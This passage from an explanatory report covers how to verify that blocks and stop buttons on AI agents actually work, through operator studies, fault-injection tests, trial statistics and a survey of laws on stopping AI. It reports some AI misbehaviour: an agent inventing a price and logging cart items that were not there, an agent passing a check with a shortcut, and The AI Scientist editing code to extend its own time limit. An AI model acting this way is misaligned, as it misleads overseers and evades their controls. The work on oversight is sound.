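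Alarms can also be graded to show how likely a real problem is. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with ordinary on/off alarms. Participants did a second task at the same time, and in some conditions they could check an alarm against the underlying data. With graded alarms, people reported more trust, complied more often and did better at both tasks. Being able to check the data improved their responses to both kinds of alarm. It took time away from the second task only with ordinary alarms, presumably because the grades helped people decide which alarms to check.

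Mismatch alarms could have two grades. Suppose the dashboard shows "possible mismatch" after one failed check and then sends a probe. If the probe confirms that the agent can still act, the label changes to "confirmed". Assume that the probe detects 95% of real lapses, wrongly confirms 0.1% of false alarms, and makes its errors independently of the first check. The two real lapses and 12 false alarms each hour would then divide between the two grades as follows.

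| Grade | Real lapses per hour | False alarms per hour | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 1.9 | 0.012 | 99% |
| Possible | 0.1 | 11.99 | 0.8% |

An operator could reasonably act on every confirmed alarm immediately. The risk is that operators would soon learn to ignore the lower grade, which would still contain one real lapse every ten hours. The dashboard would therefore have to keep checking the blocks in that grade automatically.

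### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

The experiments described so far used gauges, cockpits and simple signals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people judging whether an AI agent had done its job properly. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and records its steps as text and screenshots.

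In the first study, participants ran three jobs at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the attempts that reached a result, the agent got one of nine wrong for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium. Its most common error in the aquarium task was making up an estimate for a child's ticket price it could not find. Six participants received such an estimate, and only three noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the cart when the cart held only two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

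The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished job: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with clickable evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes on average compared with six and a half for the others.

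Participants used each display for different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Their explanations may be more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the full record of the agent's work. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

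| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The effect size is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the data, and 0.8 counts as large. The intervals are wide because the study was small, and the interval for time includes zero. The direction of the results is still worrying, because people worked faster and felt more confident but were hardly more accurate.

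The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the old interface and 13 of 24 with the new one. The two extra correct judgments with the new interface came from participants accepting right answers, so it did not help them catch more errors.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the highly visible check marks made people more confident, though they did not test the marks separately. They placed the marks by hand according to the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green mark.

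### Could a "verified" label cause overconfidence?

A "verified" label on a block could plausibly have the same effect, since the label and the check mark both reduce a complicated question to a green mark. One participant said of the check mark that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". This is an inference, because none of the three studies tested such labels or asked participants to confirm that an agent had stopped.

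Unlike the check marks, which repeated the agent's own account, a verified state rests on independent evidence. The question is also narrower, and checking whether an account can still send email is much easier than checking whether an agent found the best price for a family's aquarium visits. If the label is right 969 times out of 970, an operator should feel confident.

A rough calculation shows how much the source of the label matters. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 100,000 blocks fail, and the check misses 480 of those failures, mostly because of shared faults. Suppose operators with no label investigate half of their blocks by hand, but any green label makes them confident enough to investigate only a tenth. Suppose also that investigating a failed block always reveals the failure, and that operators deal with every failure the check detects.

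| Display | Failed blocks that look safe or have no label | Share that operators investigate | Failures that remain undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| "Blocked", repeating the order | 2,000 | 10% | 1,800 |
| "Verified", after the check | 480 | 10% | 432 |

With these numbers, a label that repeats the order is worse than no label, because it makes operators more confident without giving them any evidence. The verified label is better than no label, even though it makes operators as complacent as the label that repeats the order. The real effect on operators' habits is unknown, but even if the verified label stopped them from investigating at all, only 480 failures would go undiscovered, fewer than half the number with no label.

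The 432 remaining failures could still include the most serious ones. If the registry lists an agent under the wrong email account, a confident operator is unlikely to find the mistake. An operator may also take "verified" to mean that the agent has stopped everywhere when the check covered only its email.

A more specific label could reduce the second problem. "Email refused at 14:03, payments not checked" gives the operator a reason to look at payments. The second study provides some support for this. A participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, and thought the other two displays suggested confidence where there was none.

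### Whether people can supervise fast agents at all

Even a perfectly calibrated operator needs time to read the screen and act. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, that companies often treat the user as the safety mechanism without making supervision possible. To intervene in time, a person needs to understand the agent, see what it is doing and have meaningful control over it. A pause button provides only part of this. Without these conditions, people may get the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

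Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answer passed because it was within the allowed margin. When the team reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

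Another possible error was even harder to see. Some programming languages number video frames from zero and others from one. An agent that confuses the two conventions can shift every label by one frame, and the resulting graph will still look plausible.

The laboratory team reviewed the runs after they had finished, so these cases show how hard some errors are to find even for experts with plenty of time, not how quickly people can react. Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring is harder still, because plans and information keep changing while a person is trying to understand them. They cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading those messages would take about half an hour.

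In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people do some web tasks alone and supervise OpenAI's Operator agent on others, watching recordings as if they were live. The websites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as boxes ticked in advance. People did better supervising than working alone on ten of the designs, equally well on four and worse on two. When supervising, they often avoided the manipulation by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without identifying the trick.

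When supervising, participants also tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Eight said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Participants were watching recordings they could pause, so supervising a live agent would probably be harder.

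Some failures do their damage faster than an operator can respond. If an operator needs a minute to notice an alarm, understand it and click Block, an agent that deletes ten records a second will delete 600 before it is blocked. Better displays and training might halve the response time, but they could not reduce it to a fraction of a second.

It is best to let automatic stops act before the operator does. Passi and Singh recommend setting limits before an agent runs, for example on the services it can reach or the number of tool requests it can make. If the mail service limits the refund agent to 20 messages an hour, a faulty agent can send at most 20 wrong promises in that time, however slowly the operator reacts. When the agent reaches the limit, the system can revoke its access and then alert a person.

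The agent must not be able to change such a limit. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A limit enforced outside the agent, for example by the mail service, is much harder to evade this way.

Automatic stops have drawbacks too. A limit of 20 messages will interrupt an agent doing legitimate work on a busy day, and a limit of 2,000 may do little good. Someone also has to predict which actions need limits. Passi and Singh found a similar dilemma in the instructions people give agents, since sparse instructions leave too much to the agent and exhaustive ones take so long to write that delegating the work is no longer worthwhile. They also warn that people become complacent about agents that rarely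 fail. The same could happen with automatic stops, so the dashboard has to verify them as well as manual ones.

After an automatic stop, the operator is usually less hurried. They have to find out what triggered the stop, which emails went out before it and whether a helper is still running. Someone must then decide whether the agent can safely restart, and Passi and Singh advise organizations to settle in advance who has the authority and time to make such decisions. Taking half an hour to read the agents' messages may be acceptable before restoring the agent's access, though it is too slow to stop an email that leaves in ten seconds.

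## Testing a dashboard and what the rules require

Real failures are rare, and a dashboard that wrongly shows a safe state hides them, so a company has to make blocks fail on purpose to test its dashboard. The tester breaks one part of the system and compares the screen with a separate record of what the agent could do.

### Six measures

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| False-safe rate | Failed blocks that the screen still shows as safe after the time allowed for detection | All failed blocks |
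| False-mismatch rate | Checks that report a mismatch although the block is working | All checks on working blocks |
| Time from command to verification | Total time from each order to the first "verified" label | Working blocks that reached "verified" |
| Time to show a failed block | Total time from each failure to the first "failed" label | Failed blocks that reached "failed" |
| Share with independent evidence | Safety states with current evidence that does not come from the order itself | All safety states in force |
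| Share of time stale or unknown | Block-hours with the label "stale" or "unknown" | All block-hours |

A block-hour is one block in force for one hour.

The false-safe rate needs a time allowance because a block that lapses between two checks will look safe until the next check. If labels expire after six minutes, six minutes is a reasonable allowance.

The choice of denominator makes a big difference. In the earlier example without shared faults, the check passed 100 of 2,000 failed blocks, a false-safe rate of 5%. Those 100 were only about 0.1% of all the blocks that passed. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on how often blocks fail, so the first is better for comparing two dashboards.

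The time to show a failure runs from the order if the block never worked, or from the lapse if it worked and then lapsed. On the invoice agent's screen, Helper 3's failure took one minute to appear as "NOT PAUSED", and the whole pause took three minutes to reach "5 of 5 confirmed".

Averages can hide the worst cases. If 90 blocks reach "verified" in ten seconds and ten never do, the average of the recorded times is still ten seconds. The tester should also report the slowest times and the number of blocks that never reached the label.

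For the last measure, for example, 200 blocks in force for a day make 4,800 block-hours. If the checking program is down for 30 minutes and labels expire after six minutes, each block is stale for about 24 minutes. That adds up to 80 block-hours, or 1.7% of the total.

A company should publish all six measures together, because doing well on only one is easy. For example, a dashboard that always shows "unknown" has a false-safe rate of zero, and one that never reports a mismatch has no false mismatches.

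### Breaking the path and the checks

Fault injection means deliberately causing a specific fault to see how a system responds. Joshi did this with a relay, a small program between the harness and the model provider that could delay a reply, cut the connection or return an error. A dashboard test can inject faults in the same way at every stage between the operator's click and the agent, and in every check.

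The table uses the agent that sends refund emails. The first eight faults affect the block and the last five affect the checks.

| Part | Fault | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's connection | The order never leaves the browser. | Failed |
| Control service | It stores the rule but does not send it on. | Failed |
| Tool gateway | It receives the rule but does not apply it. | Failed |
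| Credentials | The script's old token still works. | Failed, until the token expires |
| Running script | It ignores the stop. | Failed, naming the script |
| Helper agent | It is missing from the registry. | Failed, with the helper added to the count |
| Nightly job | It restores access at midnight. | Verified, then failed |
| Mail service | It still has messages in its queue. | New mail blocked, queued mail not stopped |
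| Probe | It uses an account that could never send mail. | Unknown |
| Mail log | It runs four minutes behind. | Unknown until the log catches up |
| Settings read-back | It returns yesterday's copy. | Unknown |
| Process list | It comes back empty because of an error. | Unknown |
| Checking program | It crashes after verifying the block. | Stale once the label expires |

In the last five rows, the block works but the named check provides no usable evidence. The expected label applies only if no other current check covers the same action.

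Testing these faults one at a time would miss some of the worst failures. If the probe uses an account that could never send mail, the mail service refuses the test message and the screen shows "verified". That label happens to be correct when there is no other fault, so the problem appears only when the tester also breaks the gateway and the screen still shows "verified" while the agent is sending email. Pairing each of the eight block faults with each of the five check faults gives 40 further tests. The tester should also run trials with no faults to measure false mismatches.

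The tester must record what really happened from a source the dashboard does not use. If both relied on the same mail log, a delay in that log would make both records wrong in the same way. For the refund agent, the tester could own every mailbox the agent writes to and number each message as it arrives. For running programs, a separate monitor could record when each one starts and ends.

Test equipment can also produce misleading results. Joshi's relay timed out when a provider had been silent for about six minutes. This timeout could have been mistaken for the harness's own behavior, so Joshi bypassed the relay when testing long silences.

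One of Joshi's results shows why the screen has to be compared with a separate record. When the provider reported that it was overloaded on every request, the harness displayed the time at which it would give up. In three runs, it gave up about five minutes earlier than that. The wait was limited by both the number of retry rounds and the total time, but the screen showed only the time limit. The deadline had passed its own tests, and Joshi found the error only by comparing the displayed time with the real one.

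It makes sense to read the screen as well as the data behind it. Joshi found that tests of individual components passed while the installed application was wrong. In one case, it showed the user a sentence written for the model.

### Catching errors of timing

Some faults appear only if the operator clicks Stop at a particular moment, so Joshi's scripted stop tests press it at six points: before a request goes to the model, while the reply is arriving, while an approval request is open, during a slow add-on script, while a tool is running, and while the harness is waiting to retry. After each stop, the tests check for new tool runs, new requests to the model and leftover processes. They also check what the harness reported to the model and whether the program exited properly.

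Joshi repeats two of these tests, the open approval and the slow script, 30 times each. If a timing fault appears in one run in ten, three runs would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), but 30 runs would miss it only about 4% (0.9³⁰). One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause is still unknown.

Two events within the same millisecond can get the same timestamp, which makes their order hard to establish. A test might then wrongly count a request as coming after a stop. Joshi uses sequence numbers instead, and a dashboard test could do the same for emails and block orders.

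The tester also has to show that the test can fail. Joshi planted small mistakes in a copy of the harness, such as swapping the order of two results, and confirmed that the tests caught them. For a dashboard, an obvious mistake to plant is a label that turns green as soon as the operator clicks. If the test still passes, it isn't detecting false-safe displays.

### A checklist applied to one harness

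Joshi turned the 30 design decisions into a checklist and applied it to Crewroom. Eleven items held, 14 did not and five were untested.

An item failed if a single run contradicted any part of it, so the scoring was stricter than it may look. For example, the stop item failed because of the interrupted command described earlier, even though the harness met part of the requirement. One fault could also cause several items to fail, and the 14 failures came from 12 distinct observations.

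The items that passed included matching each result to the right tool request and reporting a helper agent's failure to the main agent. The untested items included approval requests, because the harness ran in a mode with nobody present to answer them. Joshi kept untested items separate from passes, and a dashboard should likewise keep "unknown" separate from "verified".

These figures come from one harness, scored by its builder, and Joshi ran most scenarios only once, with a scripted program in place of a real model. But the harness had these 14 failures even though it already had 1,126 test files. A company that has thoroughly tested its dashboard's components could still learn a lot from deliberately breaking the whole system.

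### How many trials are enough

Suppose a dashboard makes no false-safe display in n trials with failed blocks. This does not prove that its false-safe rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false-safe display is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the bound p is 0.99%. A dashboard with a higher false-safe rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials. For large n, p is close to 3 ÷ n.

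| False-safe rate to rule out | Trials needed with no false-safe display | Trials needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, so that they aren't tempted to stop after a good run or to keep adding trials after a bad one until the result looks acceptable.

A false-safe rate of 1% would be quite good. At that rate, if 2% of blocks fail and the check passes 99% of working blocks, as in the earlier example, about 1 in 4,850 green labels would be wrong.

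The calculation depends heavily on the trials being independent. Software often does the same thing every time, so 300 repeats of one fault may show little more than a single trial. Suppose the tester runs 30 faults ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same fault is 0.5. A standard correction for grouped data gives the effective number of trials as

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55.

The upper bound is then about 5% instead of 1%. More faults and more varied timing would help more than further repeats.

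The bound also applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If one fault in a hundred always fools the dashboard, the overall rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that fault can fool the dashboard every time. A random sample is therefore a poor guide to attacks, and the tester should list the results for each fault separately.

### An experiment with operators

Fault injection tests the dashboard but not how operators respond to it. A fairly simple experiment could show whether a "verified" label helps them or makes them careless.

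Participants would be people who already manage software for a company. Each would supervise 20 simulated agents for two hours, answer routine approval requests and block any agent that misbehaved. Half the participants, chosen at random, would see "blocked" as soon as they clicked to block an agent. The others would see whether a check had verified the block. Both groups could open the same mail log in two clicks, so everyone could find a failed block.

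All the blocks would work in the first hour, to give participants time to get used to the display. In the second hour, four would fail without warning:

- The gateway ignores a rule.
- A helper agent keeps working.
- A restart gives an agent its access back.
- The registry lists the wrong email account, so the check passes and the screen wrongly shows "verified".

The group with verified states should do better on the first three, because their screen shows the failure. The wrong-account failure tests for overconfidence. If participants who see "verified" find it less often than those who see "blocked", the label has made them less careful. Leaving this failure out would bias the experiment in favor of the verified display.

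The order of the failures should vary between participants. Someone who has found one failure will probably be more suspicious, so the first failure is the best measure of complacency.

An operator can see a failure and still be unable to stop the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates monitoring from intervention in its framework for human oversight. Successful monitoring requires that information is available and that people detect it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention requires that they are able to act and that the action is feasible. The experiment can record whether each requirement was met.

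| Requirement | What to record for each failed block |
|---|---|
| Information is available | When evidence of the failure first appeared on the screen or in the log |
| The operator detects it | Whether the participant looked at it, using clicks or eye tracking |
| The operator interprets it correctly | The answer to "Can this agent still send email?" |
| The operator is able to act | Whether the participant knew about a stronger stop and had permission to use it |
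| The action is feasible | Whether the stronger stop worked, and how long it took |

The question about email could itself alert participants, so it should also appear for blocks that are working.

To test whether it matters that people can act directly, half of each group could have a button that revokes an agent's access, while the other half must ask an administrator who replies after five minutes. An agent that sends one email every ten seconds would send 30 during that wait. If the verified display helps people in both halves notice failures but reduces the number of emails only among those with the button, the remaining problem is that the others lack permission to revoke access themselves, which a better display will not fix.

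In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish oversight, which can be observation alone, from control, which includes the capacity to act. They argue that oversight can prevent harm only if someone also has control.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so the main outcome should be the number of emails sent after each block failed. Other outcomes would be the share of failures found, the time taken, the number of working blocks that participants stopped again unnecessarily, and their confidence in each block.

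A display that helps people find failures may distract them from other work, so the experiment could also measure workload. Researchers could record how quickly and accurately participants answer approval requests, and ask them to complete the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration.

If 50% of one group and 80% of the other would find a particular failure, an experiment with about 40 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 50% and 65%, it would need about 170 people per group for the same chance. The effect on the wrong-account failure could easily be that small, so it would not be very reassuring if an experiment with 40 people per group found no overconfidence.

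### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It requires providers to enable a human overseer to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then "come to a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define "safe state".

The requirement does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment delayed the rules for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products is now August 2028. The amendment did not change the human oversight duties.

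Many agents will probably remain outside Article 14 even then. An agent that sorts job applications is likely to count as high-risk, while one that answers refund complaints may not.

A stop button that leaves an agent running arguably fails Article 14, since the procedure has to bring the system to a halt. A provider would have good reason to test the button before selling the system. The provider must also assess the necessary oversight measures in its technical documentation, where results from a fault-injection test would fit well. But these requirements concern the system's design and do not require anyone to check that the system has stopped after an operator presses the button.

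The Act also requires a company to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. *The Law of Stop* concludes that none of the Act's duties requires anyone to confirm that a system has stopped running.

### Stopping requirements in other laws

*The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

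| Law | Who can order or must carry out a stop | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Human overseers, companies using the system, providers and authorities | The system, its use or its sale, depending on who acts |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. | The system or service |
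| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers after a serious incident, or the authorities | The system |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Providers that find illegal content, or regulators | The content or the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | Providers that find a major security threat, or regulators | The service |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation | The violation, which may mean withdrawing the service |
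| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider whose licensee has removed the ability to label AI content | The licensee's use of the system |

Only the first three target a running system. The others stop a service or someone's use of it, but the underlying system may keep running elsewhere.

None of the seven provisions requires proof that a stop worked. China's 2026 measures come closest, since a provider that limits or stops a service because of a security threat must store the relevant records. Those records might show whether the service stopped, but the measures do not require them to. Vietnam's authorities can require a system to be reassessed after an incident, which could include testing the stop. California gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a license and lets officials sue a licensee that carries on, but does not require the licensee to show that it has stopped.

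A regulator could still ask for evidence in a particular case. Under the EU Act, for example, national authorities can step in if a company's corrective action is inadequate, and they would need some way to judge whether it is adequate. Such a request is a much weaker check than a standing duty to verify each stop, because it depends on an authority already looking into the system.

Some voluntary standards are more specific. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires the company's developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint. That is nearly the same quantity as the time from command to verification, though the standard requires only a description, not a measurement. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 and has not passed, would require large developers to be able to stop their models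 and to preserve data when the government orders a stop.

The main obstacle to stopping AI agents may be a lack of technical means rather than legal authority. *The Law of Stop* also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In 35 of them, an autonomous system could in principle have been stopped but the means to stop it did not exist, and in 30 of those the missing means were technical. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so this is weak evidence about agents that send email or make payments.

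A legal requirement for proof could be short. The US rule on valve indicators is one sentence long and lets the plant choose the sensor. A similar rule for agents could require direct evidence of whether a blocked agent can still act. Testing compliance would be harder than writing the rule. Gaube and colleagues note that criteria for human oversight are difficult to make measurable, and that standard evaluation methods may not be enough.

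Companies that buy agent software can require testing without waiting for such a law. A bank could require the dashboard to pass 300 varied trials without a false-safe display before buying, and ask the seller for the list of faults and the result of each trial.
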